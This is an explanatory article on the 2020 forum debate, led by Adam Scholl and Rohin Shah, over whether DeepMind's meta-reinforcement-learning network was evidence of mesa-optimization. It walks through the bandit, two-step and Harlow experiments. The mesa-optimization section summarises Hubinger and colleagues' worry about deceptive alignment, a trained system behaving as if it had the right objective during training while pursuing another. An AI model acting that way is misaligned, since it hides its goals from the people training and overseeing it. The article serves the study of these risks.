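# The 2020 alignment debate over DeepMind's prefrontal meta-reinforcement-learning result

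## What was the debate about, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

In August 2020, people who study or follow AI safety argued online about a neural network that had kept improving after its training stopped. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, had published the result two years earlier as a contribution to neuroscience. Adam Scholl, who started the discussion, thought the network might be an early case of something safety researchers had recently warned about, in which training unintentionally produces a system that does its own optimizing. Rohin Shah and others accepted the measurements but replied that anyone familiar with the theory of the field would have expected the network's behaviour, and that this behaviour revealed very little about what went on inside it.

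### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number (the reward) from its surroundings, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. A program learning the video game Pong starts by moving its paddle at random and receives a reward whenever the ball gets past the opponent. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. A decent policy for Pong might be to move the paddle up if the ball is above it and down otherwise.

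In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large set of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Much of the 2020 argument depends on the difference between a network's weights and its activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterward. Activations are the units' values while the network runs, and they change with every input. A network that labels photographs has the same weights whether it is shown a cat or a bus, but different activations.

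A photograph-labelling network normally starts afresh with each picture. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so that traces of earlier inputs persist, and this gives it a memory. Imagine a box with two buttons, each of which sometimes gives out a sweet, and a recurrent network with a single unit that chooses which button to press. After each press the unit receives an input x. This is +1 if the outcome favours the left button (left paid, or right failed to pay) and −1 if it favours the right. The unit's activation h then changes by the rule

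h(new) = 0.8 × h(old) + x

and the network presses left whenever h is zero or more. Suppose that h starts at 0, and that the left button pays twice and then fails twice. The activation goes to 1, then 1.8, then 0.44, then −0.65, at which point the network switches to the right button. Experience has changed its behaviour, yet the two weights (0.8 on the old activation, 1 on the input) are what they were at the start. All of the change is in h.

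The two-button box is a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *RL²* (2016), a paper by Duan, Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, uses the standard version. There are k arms, and arm i pays out with a fixed probability pᵢ that the player does not know. The player tries to collect as much as possible in a set number of pulls. This is difficult because each pull used on a doubtful arm leaves one fewer for the arm that looks best so far. If the left arm has paid on two pulls out of three and the right arm has failed on its only pull, the right arm may still be better, and the player has to decide whether to use more pulls to find out. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

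A bandit problem is also a simple case of partial observability, the situation in which the current observation does not reveal everything that matters. In noughts and crosses the board shows a player all there is to know, and how the position arose makes no difference to the best move. In poker the opponent's cards are out of sight, and a good player infers something about them from the betting. The unseen facts in a bandit problem are the payoff probabilities, and the only evidence about them during play lies in earlier pulls. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, a DeepMind paper, accordingly make the action at step t a function of the whole history of the episode so far:

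Hₜ = {x₀, a₀, r₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ}

Here x is what the agent observes, a is its actions and r is its rewards. Duan and colleagues make the same point in terms of belief. When different tasks call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which task it faces, and it can form that belief only from what has happened so far.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means getting better at picking up new tasks of a familiar kind. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) illustrate it with a psychology experiment from the 1940s. Monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which brought a food reward. They saw the same pair six times, with left and right shuffled at random, and then a new pair. Over time, the monkeys learned a strategy that worked for new pairs,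 which was to guess the first time and then choose whichever object the outcome had shown to be the rewarded one, wherever it stood.

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) applies this idea to programs that train on reward. In Wang and colleagues' 2016 procedure, each episode begins by resetting the network's activations and drawing a new task at random from a family of related tasks. The network receives its own last action and the resulting reward as inputs. Over many episodes, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the outer learner, adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. The inner learner is whatever adaptation the trained network carries out in its activations within an episode. In the two-button example, the outer learner would be the process that arrived at 0.8 after thousands of boxes, and the inner learner would be the running adjustment of h for the current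 box.

Researchers test for an inner learner by freezing the weights, which switches off the outer learner, then giving the network a new task and checking whether its choices improve. Any improvement must then come from the activations. In their full paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) reported such improvement on bandits and several other tasks, and proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way. They described the inner learner as a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, "implemented entirely in the prefrontal network's activation dynamics". Scholl quoted that phrase, and much of the later argument concerns how much to infer from it.

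### Mesa-optimization

The safety worry originated separately, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if a training process produced a model that was itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system meets this definition, because the answer depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

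Ordinary training meets the definition of an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that score well by some measure, such as average reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its measure the base objective. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer too. It might only apply useful rules of thumb. If it instead predicts the results of several plans and picks the plan whose result scores best, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses to pick is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues take *mesa* from Greek to mean "below", as the counterpart of *meta*, "above". They apply the term mesa-optimizer to the whole trained network and warn against imagining a smaller agent inside it.

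Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results during training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to get through mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training does not favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. The paper also loosely compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced humans, who plan and pursue goals of their own and sometimes decide not to have children.

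Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" for the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and "outer alignment" for the older problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want. They thought a learned optimizer was dangerous because its skill may carry over to new circumstances while its objective does not, so that it competently pursues the wrong thing. It might also take extreme measures, well outside its intended behaviour, to raise its score, and it could arise in a project whose programmers had not planned to build an optimizer. They worried most that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective would behave during training as though it had the right one, which they called deceptive alignment.

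Hubinger and colleagues were confident that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. But they wrote that the conditions under which training finds such systems were very poorly understood, so an apparent example in a real network was bound to attract attention. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues had already cited the meta-reinforcement-learning work of Duan and colleagues as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. One disputed point in 2020 was whether learning with frozen weights meets the Hubinger paper's definition of an optimizer, which requires internal search.

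### The forums, the people and the dates

The debate took place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a community forum about reasoning that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The same team runs the Alignment Forum for safety researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers' votes give each post a score, called karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Moderators also "curate" about three posts a week, which means they feature them prominently on the site and send them to a mailing list.

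Scholl wrote notes on the 2018 paper and on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, its senior author and DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, on episode 106 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* (2020). He said in the discussion that he neither worked in machine learning nor did safety research. Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, discussed Scholl's post in a longer one. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the 2019 paper with four others, and the essayist Gwern Branwen also took part.

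Scholl argued that the DeepMind result was tentative evidence that training tends to produce learned optimizers, because a second learning algorithm had appeared in a network that nobody had designed to contain one. Shah argued that any good policy for a partially observable task must depend on history, so the result follows from basic reinforcement-learning theory and provides almost no evidence about search inside the network.

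| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and Duan and colleagues at OpenAI and Berkeley publish separate papers on meta-RL in recurrent networks |
| 14 May 2018 | DeepMind announces the prefrontal cortex paper by Wang and colleagues |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues introduce the term "mesa-optimization" |
| 3 July 2020 | The Lex Fridman Podcast releases its interview with Botvinick |
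| 12 August 2020 | Scholl posts his notes |
| 16 August 2020 | LessWrong's moderators curate the post |
| 18 August 2020 | Demski publishes a follow-up on mesa-optimization and inner alignment |
| 19 August 2020 | Shah posts his critique under Scholl's notes |
| 23 August 2020 | The main exchange ends |

Shah had posted a shorter version of the critique under Demski's post and copied much of it into his comment on Scholl's notes. He wrote at greater length because of how well the notes had been received. He said they had 58 points of Alignment Forum karma before he commented, the highest score any post there had reached. Readers then began to vote the notes down, which Shah said he had not intended, since he blamed the community and not Scholl. The moderator who had curated the notes added a statement withdrawing most of the endorsement, but admitted to not having checked Shah's argument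 yet either.

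## What did the DeepMind experiments do and find?

The 2018 paper tried to explain how two systems for learning from reward fit together in the brain, a question that had no settled answer. The first system, which was already well supported, seemed to work through changes in the connections between neurons. Some brain cells use a chemical called dopamine to signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. When a result is better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections behind the action that led to it. The second system seemed to work through changes in neural activity. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had found neurons that track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which are also the ingredients of a learning algorithm.

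Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to learn on its own. Their theory has three premises. First, the prefrontal cortex and the deeper brain structures it connects to work as a recurrent network that receives information about the animal's own actions and rewards. Second, dopamine adjusts that network's weights through model-free reinforcement learning, which links rewards to the actions before them without a model of how the task works. Third, animals face a stream of related tasks rather than one task repeated. Earlier research supported each premise. The new claim was that the three together are enough to produce a second learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activity and suits the tasks the animal has met.

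### The model

To test the idea, the researchers built a small artificial version around an LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard type of recurrent network. The single unit in the two-button example lost old information at a fixed rate, but an LSTM unit keeps its stored value unless a gate changes it. A forget gate can shrink the stored value, an input gate controls how much new information enters, and an output gate controls how much passes to the rest of the network. The gates respond to the network's inputs and activity at every step, so training can produce units that hold a fact for a long time and drop it once it stops mattering.

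Most of the simulations used 48 such units. At each step, the network took in the current observation and its last action and reward. It output a probability for each available action and an estimate, V, of the reward still to come.

The outer learner was advantage actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm. It compares V with what actually followed:

δₜ = Rₜ − V(sₜ), where Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

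Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and Rₜ adds up the rewards from that step onward. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the last term uses the network's own estimate of the rewards after the k steps in the sum. If V is 0.5 and R is 0.9, δ is 0.4, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the action just taken more probable in that situation. A negative δ makes it less probable. The algorithm also uses this error to move V toward R, and a separate term encourages varied choices so that training does not settle on one action too soon. In the theory, δ represents dopamine.

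The researchers trained and tested the model using their 2016 procedure and froze its weights during every test. They chose settings that had worked in earlier projects rather than tuning the model to match animal data closely, and they looked for similarities to that data in the overall pattern.

### The two-armed bandit

The paper opens with simulations of a two-armed bandit from the team's 2016 work. Wang and colleagues had trained the network on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls each. Every episode had its own pair of payoff probabilities, drawn independently between 0 and 1. They then froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes. The network tried both arms early in an episode and gradually settled on the better one. It took longer to settle when the arms paid 60% and 40% of the time than when they paid 75% and 25%, as expected, since close odds are harder to tell apart.

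The researchers scored performance by cumulative regret, the reward a player can expect to lose by pulling inferior arms:

regret after T pulls = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T

The best arm pays with probability μ*, and the arm pulled at step t pays with probability μ(aₜ). If the two arms pay with probabilities of 75% and 25%, each pull of the worse arm adds the difference, 0.5, to the player's regret, so a player who chose at random for 100 pulls would have a regret of about 25.

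The researchers compared the network with three hand-designed bandit methods. Gittins indices come from calculating the best possible strategy. UCB (upper confidence bound) pulls the arm with the highest plausible payoff, so it tends to favor arms it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's payoff from the evidence so far and pulls the arm with the highest guess. The network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than Gittins indices. Its curve averages the five best of 100 randomly chosen training configurations. The researchers picked those five using half of the test episodes and plotted results from the other half. This guards against lucky runs, but the curve still describes well-tuned networks. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance.

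The inner learner also depended on the tasks the network had trained on. If the two payoff probabilities always add up to 1, a failure on the left arm is evidence that the right arm is better. Networks trained on such linked arms found the better arm sooner than networks trained on independent arms. Ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling cannot use the link, because they treat the arms as unrelated. However, the networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms.

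The researchers also examined the activity inside one trained network. As evidence built up during an episode, the pattern of activity moved in one of two directions, corresponding to the two arms. In hard problems, it sometimes moved in the direction of one arm, then reversed when the results of later pulls contradicted the early ones.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the network's activity implements "a full-fledged RL procedure" because it copes with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, maintains a representation of value, and progressively adjusts its policy. The experiments measured the improvement with frozen weights, but calling the process a full reinforcement-learning algorithm is an interpretation. A network that kept a running tally of evidence for each arm and chose accordingly could behave in much the same way, and people may reasonably disagree about whether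 that counts as a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

A network's exploration may not be a way of gathering information. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) trained 24 designs of recurrent network on a harder bandit, with four arms whose payoffs drift over time. The best design scored about as well as 31 human volunteers. The people tended to gather information by favouring arms they were uncertain about, but the networks did not favour these arms. The networks explored when expected reward was low, much as if they followed a simple rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. Other training tasks can produce behaviour that looks more deliberate. In one of the 2016 bandits, the network learned to start by pulling a poorly paying arm that revealed which other arm paid best.

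### Six experiments from neuroscience

The bulk of the 2018 paper recreates six earlier experiments on animals and people.

| Task | Finding to reproduce | LSTM units | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets with shifting payoffs | Monkeys divide their choices according to what each target yields, and prefrontal neurons track choices and rewards | 48 | About 15,000 |
| Volatile bandit | People learn faster when payoffs change often | 48 | 40,000 |
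| Reversal task | Monkeys' dopamine responses reflect a change in value that they have only inferred | 48 | 100,000 |
| Risky lever | Blocking or triggering dopamine changes rats' choices | Two networks of 48 | About 67,000 |
| Two-step task | Rats and people take account of how actions lead to outcomes | 48 | 10,000 |
| Harlow task | Monkeys learn which of two new objects pays after one trial | 256 | About 100,000 on each of 32 parallel threads |

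In the first task, a target becomes more likely to give a reward the longer the player goes without choosing it. The probability of a reward is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹, where p₀ is the target's baseline probability and n is the number of trials since the player last chose it. A target with a baseline of 10% therefore gives a reward 41% of the time when n is 4. Even a poor target is worth choosing occasionally, and the monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards they got from each target. The network did the same, including at baseline values that the researchers had left out of its training. Individual units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did. These correlations show that the information was present in the network, but not how the network used it.

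The volatile bandit gives a closer view of the inner learner. In stable stretches the better arm paid 75% of the time for 100 trials, and in volatile stretches the arms swapped between 80% and 20% every 25 trials. To measure how fast the network adapted, the researchers fitted a textbook learning rule to its choices:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

V is now the estimated value of an arm, r is the latest outcome and α is the learning rate, which ranges from 0, where the latest outcome has no effect, to 1, where only the latest outcome counts. The fitted α rose when payoffs were volatile and fell when they were stable, as it does in people. It was also orders of magnitude larger than the outer learner's learning rate of 0.00005. The comparison is loose, because the outer rate scales small changes to thousands of weights, whereas α describes how far one outcome shifts a choice. But it still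 shows that adaptation within an episode works differently from training. The textbook rule only describes the network's behavior from outside. When Wang and colleagues fitted it to a similar network in 2016, the results suggested that the network was not following the rule exactly.

The activity of 18 of the 48 units, or about 37%, tracked whether payoffs were currently volatile. When the researchers artificially suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most strongly, the network's fitted learning rate fell. This is evidence that these units helped control how fast the network adapted.

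### Prediction errors and dopamine

Two of the simulations concern the dopamine signal. In the reversal task, only one of two targets gives a reward, and the targets occasionally swap roles without warning. Once a monkey discovers that one target has changed, its dopamine response to the other target changes too, before it has tried that target again. A simple model-free learner would have to try the other target again before its response to it changed.

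The network's prediction errors showed the same effect. The error at each step is the reward plus the discounted next value estimate, minus the current estimate, and the recurrent network produces both estimates. After a surprising outcome, the network's activity switched to the pattern for "the other target is rewarded", which changed the value estimates for both targets and therefore the errors. The monkeys' dopamine response was smaller for an inferred change than for one they had experienced, and the model did not reproduce this difference. Recordings from another brain region in the same task were closer to the model.

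The risky-lever task came from an experiment in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. When experimenters blocked dopamine at the moment a large reward arrived, the rats chose that lever less often. The usual explanation is that the missing dopamine changed the strength of connections. Wang and colleagues tested another possibility by feeding the prediction error, instead of the reward, into the part of the model that chose actions. They then falsified that input, for example by subtracting 4 from the error when the risky lever gave its reward of 4. The network's weights could not change, but its preferences still shifted much as the rats' had, because the inner learner was using a false signal.

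In their summary for DeepMind's website, Wang and colleagues wrote that the frozen-weight results show that dopamine-like reward not only adjusts weights but also conveys information about a task's rules. This is true of the model, partly because the researchers designed it to receive reward or prediction error as an input. The claim that dopamine does the same in the brain is an inference from the model's resemblance to the brain.

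### The two-step task

The two-step task tests whether a learner considers how its actions lead to outcomes. It works like a game in which a player chooses between two doors, A and B. Door A usually leads to room 1 and door B to room 2, but one time in five the player ends up in the other room. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. On each trial, there is a 2.5% chance that the rooms swap reward probabilities.

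Suppose the player picks door A, lands in room 2 by a rare transition and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits the action, so it becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner credits room 2 and uses its knowledge of where the doors lead, so it becomes more likely to pick door B, the best way back to that room. Both learners would do the same thing after a common transition, so only rare transitions distinguish them.

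| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues trained eight networks on the task. With their weights frozen, the networks showed the model-based pattern, even though a model-free algorithm had trained them. The researchers then compared one network's prediction errors over 30 episodes with those of a model-based and a model-free algorithm given the same choices and outcomes. The model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). For the model-free algorithm, the r² in the published figure is 0.00000058.

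The near-zero second number means that the model-free algorithm explained nothing beyond what the model-based one did. The two algorithms' errors overlap, so the researchers first removed from the model-free errors everything the model-based errors could account for, then tested what remained. A direct comparison would have given a higher figure. The model-based algorithm was also unusual in that it started with knowledge of the task's true structure and kept a running probability that room 1 was currently the good one, instead of learning a separate value for each room.

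A learner can do well with little more than that probability. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already described a "latent-state" agent that estimates which room is good and follows a fixed rule of choosing door A if it is room 1 and door B if it is room 2. The agent never works out where a door will lead. In simulations on a similar version of the task, it won about as many rewards as a model-based planner and repeated or switched choices in nearly the same pattern. Akam and colleagues also described a cruder "reward-as-cue" agent, which uses only the previous trial. It passes the basic test in the table, but trials before that one don't affect its choices.

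DeepMind's supplementary analyses ruled out the cruder strategy, because the networks' choices depended on several past trials. The analyses could not rule out the latent-state strategy, which fitted the choices about as well as model-based planning did. In 2016, after a similar result, Wang and colleagues wrote that they suspected their network was a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task.

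Later work supports that suspicion. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained new networks on the task and found that the latent-state agent predicted their trial-to-trial choice probabilities, while the model-based agent did not. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, examined how a trained network's preference shifted after each outcome. With small deviations, the shifts resembled those of a Bayesian agent that updates a single belief rather than those of model-based reinforcement learning. The 2018 measurements therefore support the claim that the network exploited the structure of the task, but they do not show that it looked ahead, which matters for whether the result involves search.

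The researchers knew that the two-step task could not settle this, and their supplement includes a more direct test of planning. A network with 128 units moved around a fixed map of 32 states, with two possible moves from each. Every episode began with a new layout of rewards, which the network received as an input. One state was worth 5, ten were worth 1 and the other 21 were worth −1. The network had five steps to process the layout and then made five moves. More than a billion layouts were possible, far more than training could cover. On layouts that were not used in training, the network came close to the best possible score and did better than an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward.

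During the five waiting steps, the network's estimate of its future reward grew steadily more accurate, so it was doing useful computation before its first move. The researchers thought this looked like an idiosyncratic kind of planning, but did not work out what procedure the network used. The test is separate from the claim about a second learning algorithm, because the network did not have to discover the rewards by trial and error.

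### The Harlow task

In most of the other simulations, a network could do well by working out which of a few familiar situations it was in. That was not enough in the simulation of Harlow's monkey experiment, because every episode introduced two unfamiliar images. The network received an 84 × 84 pixel picture and turned its view left or right. It had to centre its view on a cross, for a reward of 0.2, and then on one of the two images. One image gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, and a new pair appeared after six trials, as in the original experiment.

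Wang and colleagues tested the trained networks on 1,000 images withheld from training. After a first guess, successful networks chose the rewarded image almost every time, so they needed only one outcome to associate a new image with reward. To check that the model was not relying on a simpler strategy, the researchers also trained it on a variant in which the unrewarded image changed on every trial, and it performed equally well.

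However, the one-trial learning curve is an average over only the 14 of 50 trained networks (28%) that reached top performance. The networks spent much of early training learning more basic skills, such as staying turned toward the screen, and the successful ones took between 1,810 and 29,080 episodes to get past this stage. The design of the network also made a difference. In the 2016 version of the experiment, 26% of networks with a single LSTM reached top performance, compared with 43% of those with two stacked LSTMs.

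## Did the learning emerge by itself, or was it trained for?

Scholl called his notes *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, and the word "spontaneous" matters to his argument. If a second learning algorithm appeared in DeepMind's network without anyone intending it, other projects might also produce learned optimizers by accident. The result is much weaker evidence for that possibility if the researchers deliberately set up the training to produce one.

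### Botvinick's account

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Botvinick described meta-learning as one learning algorithm giving rise to another. In early work on the idea, one algorithm adjusted the settings of an existing one. His group started with a single algorithm, and a second emerged "out of thin air", which seemed "almost magical" to them when they first realized it. He contrasted this with meta-learning methods that people had engineered on purpose. In his group's version, he said, "you can't stop" a second algorithm from appearing whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes how that memory works, and the training consists of a series of interrelated tasks.

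Scholl concluded that the researchers had not been trying to design a meta-learning algorithm and that the result had surprised them. He also took Botvinick to think that learning algorithms that produce other learning algorithms are a "strong attractor", meaning roughly that a search for good learning algorithms will tend to find one of this kind.

Scholl's quotations match the transcript apart from small differences in wording, but his paraphrases go further than Botvinick did. Botvinick spoke of interrelated tasks, while Scholl lists "a sequence of similar input data" as a condition, which describes nearly all training. A network that learns to label photographs of pets sees similar data throughout, but the correct label for a cat never changes, so the network gains nothing by learning anew while it runs. Botvinick's condition is narrower because it requires the best behaviour to change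 from task to task while some underlying structure stays the same.

Botvinick also did not say, when he discussed the paper, that his group had found meta-learning without looking for it. He said they had been looking at what happens when a recurrent network trains on related tasks, and had started to realize that "a form of meta learning spontaneously happens". That sounds like a surprise, but he had already worked on meta-learning. He mentioned an earlier project that used a different kind of memory, made of separate slots that the network could read from and write to. This was the 2016 paper *Meta-learning with memory-augmented neural networks*, by Santoro, Botvinick and colleagues.

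Botvinick recalled that reinforcement learning had shaped the slot memory too, so Scholl's notes present it as another case of meta-RL. But Wang and colleagues list the Santoro paper among studies of supervised learning, in which the training algorithm has the correct answers and not just rewards. The step to reinforcement learning may still have surprised the group, but at least one of them already knew the general idea.

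### What the researchers set out to do

The two 2016 papers describe the inner learner as a goal of training. Wang and colleagues explained that the key concept was to train a recurrent network "in such a way that" it came to implement its own reinforcement-learning procedure. They took the method from Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, who in 2001 had trained recurrent networks on families of mathematical functions. At each step, the network received a number x, along with the correct y for the previous step, and had to output the matching y for the new x. If the hidden function is "multiply by 3" in one episode and "multiply by 5" in the next, a network that has just learned that 2 should have given 6 can work out that 4 should give 12. After enough training, such a network improved on new functions with its weights frozen.

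The idea was older still. Wang and colleagues cite Cotter and Conwell's 1990 paper *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, work by Younger and colleagues in 1999, and a 2002 overview by Prokhorov and colleagues of adaptive behaviour in networks with fixed weights. All of these concerned supervised learning. In their own work, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the network's last action and the reward it earned. The term "meta-RL" also appears to go back to 1996, when Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering used it for a system without a neural network.

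Duan and colleagues were more explicit, proposing to learn a fast reinforcement-learning algorithm from data instead of designing one by hand. They named their method RL² because it treats learning such an algorithm as a reinforcement-learning problem itself. They traced part of the idea to Feldbaum's 1960 dual control theory, which deals with controllers that must steer a system while still finding out its state.

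In the forum discussion, Scholl quoted Duan and colleagues to show that researchers who clearly knew machine learning had described their result much as DeepMind had. But the passage he chose describes a design decision. The network keeps its internal state from one episode to the next "so that it has the capacity to perform learning in its own hidden activations".

### What the training rewarded

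In both papers, the training algorithm increased total reward over a stretch of play long enough for early discoveries to be useful later. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. A player had five pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms, the target, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid a tenth of the target's number, so a payout of 0.2 meant the target was arm 2. The target changed at random between episodes.

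| Strategy | Average reward over five pulls |
|---|---|
| Pick one of the first ten arms and stay with it | 7 |
| Try the first ten arms one by one until the target turns up | 11 |
| Pull the eleventh arm once, then the target four times | About 20.6 |

The trained network used the third strategy. Its first pull earned an average of only 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any other arm, so an algorithm that maximized only the next reward would have discouraged that pull. Nobody programmed the network to gather information first, but the policy that did so earned nearly twice as much as the next best in the table.

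Duan and colleagues let the network keep its memory across several attempts at the same task and trained it to maximize the total reward from all of them. In their navigation experiment, a network searched a maze for a target, gaining 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.04 for every time step. It then searched the same maze again from the start with its memory intact. Because training aimed to increase the total for both attempts, the network benefited from remembering the target's position and losing fewer points on the second. In small mazes, the average successful route fell from about 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, says more generally that maximizing reward over several episodes implicitly requires a network to explore a new task as fast as possible.

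The choice of inputs also mattered. In 2016, Wang and colleagues listed three ingredients of their method: a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, a series of related tasks, and inputs that include the last action and reward. Botvinick's conditions in the interview and Scholl's notes both omit the third, even though the network's bandit performance fell to chance without the reward input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm receives the reward, but the policy need not. Without that input, a network playing a bandit task has no evidence of which arm is better, however good its memory. The three conditions in the interview are therefore not always enough, although some tasks supply the evidence in another way, as when a network sees the target in a maze.

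Even with all the ingredients in place, training does not always find a good inner learner. In Duan and colleagues' largest bandit, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned about 439 points on average, compared with 464 for the Gittins index method and 250 for random play. When the researchers trained the same type of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched that method's performance, so it could run a better algorithm than reinforcement learning had found. In the maze experiment, results varied greatly with the network's random starting weights, and even the best network sometimes failed to retain the target's location. In the Harlow task, fewer than half of the trained networks reached top performance. These results make "You can't stop it" too strong, at least as a claim about learners that work well.

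### What "spontaneous" can mean

The word "spontaneous" is accurate if it means that nobody wrote the inner learner's rules. Wang and colleagues programmed the outer learner and chose the tasks and inputs, and training found the weights that made the network adapt. Their statement that the inner learner "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered" is fair as long as one remembers that they designed the setup.

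Saying that the learning emerged by itself might instead mean that nobody intended to produce an inner learner. That may be true of when Botvinick's group first noticed the effect, since a paper written afterwards can't show what the group had expected. It isn't true of the published experiments, because by November 2016 both teams were training networks to get a second learning algorithm, and the 2018 simulations used the same procedure.

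The training objective rewarded the inner learner, though the word could also suggest that it did not. The objective did not refer to learning or specify how the network should adapt, but a network that adapted within an episode received more reward than one that did not.

Shah told Scholl that it was reasonable to describe the network both as conditioning on its observations and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm. He also agreed that the learning took place in the activations. His only objection was that readers had given the result too much weight.

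Rewarding adaptation during training does not weaken the safety argument much. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers to arise because they score well on the base objective, so an objective that favours them is part of the worry. The researchers' intentions matter more. If researchers set out to produce an inner learner, their success shows that training can produce one, but judging how often this happens by accident requires looking at projects with other goals.

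### Inner learners without explicit meta-training

Wang and colleagues found one such project at DeepMind. Mirowski and colleagues had trained networks to navigate a simulated maze whose layout stayed the same while the goal moved to a new place in each episode. The network needed about 100 steps to find the goal for the first time in an episode and about 30 steps on later visits. A network without memory, which saw only the current image, did not get faster. Mirowski and colleagues did not present this as meta-learning, but Wang and colleagues argued that it was meta-RL and that similar navigation experiments almost certainly involved it too. Whether it was an accident depends partly on how it is described, because Mirowski and colleagues presumably wanted a network that could remember where the goal was but did not think of that as a second learning algorithm.

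The maze still presented the network with a family of related tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that meta-learning can occur without one. Their report, which Botvinick co-wrote, imagines a single program that produces an endless stream of data and a network with limited memory that learns to predict it. The argument has four steps:

1. The network's memory has a finite number of possible states, so at least one state, m*, must recur over and over.
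2. Cut the stream at each visit to m*. Every piece now begins with the network in the same state, as if someone had reset its memory for a new task.
3. The program that produces the data may be in a different state at the start of each piece. The network cannot see that state, so it plays the same role as the unknown payoff probabilities of a bandit.
4. An algorithm that trains on a long enough stretch of the stream is therefore in effect training on many tasks, and it favours a network that can quickly work out which one it faces.

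Suppose the stream is text that switches between English and French. Whenever the network's memory returns to m*, it no longer holds any information about the current language, and the network predicts better if it can identify the language again from the next few words. Training therefore rewards the network for telling the two languages apart, even though nobody has divided the text into an English task and a French task.

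Ortega and colleagues noted as a drawback that people cannot easily control what a network learns in this way. They warned that it might develop undesirable properties and called this an open problem in AI safety. However, their argument is about the form of the training and sets no minimum complexity for the resulting learner. If the stream is a short repeating pattern, the "tasks" are just different places in the pattern. Their analysis also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which they called a very strong assumption. In the same report, they wrote that meta-learning relies on skillful design of the tasks.

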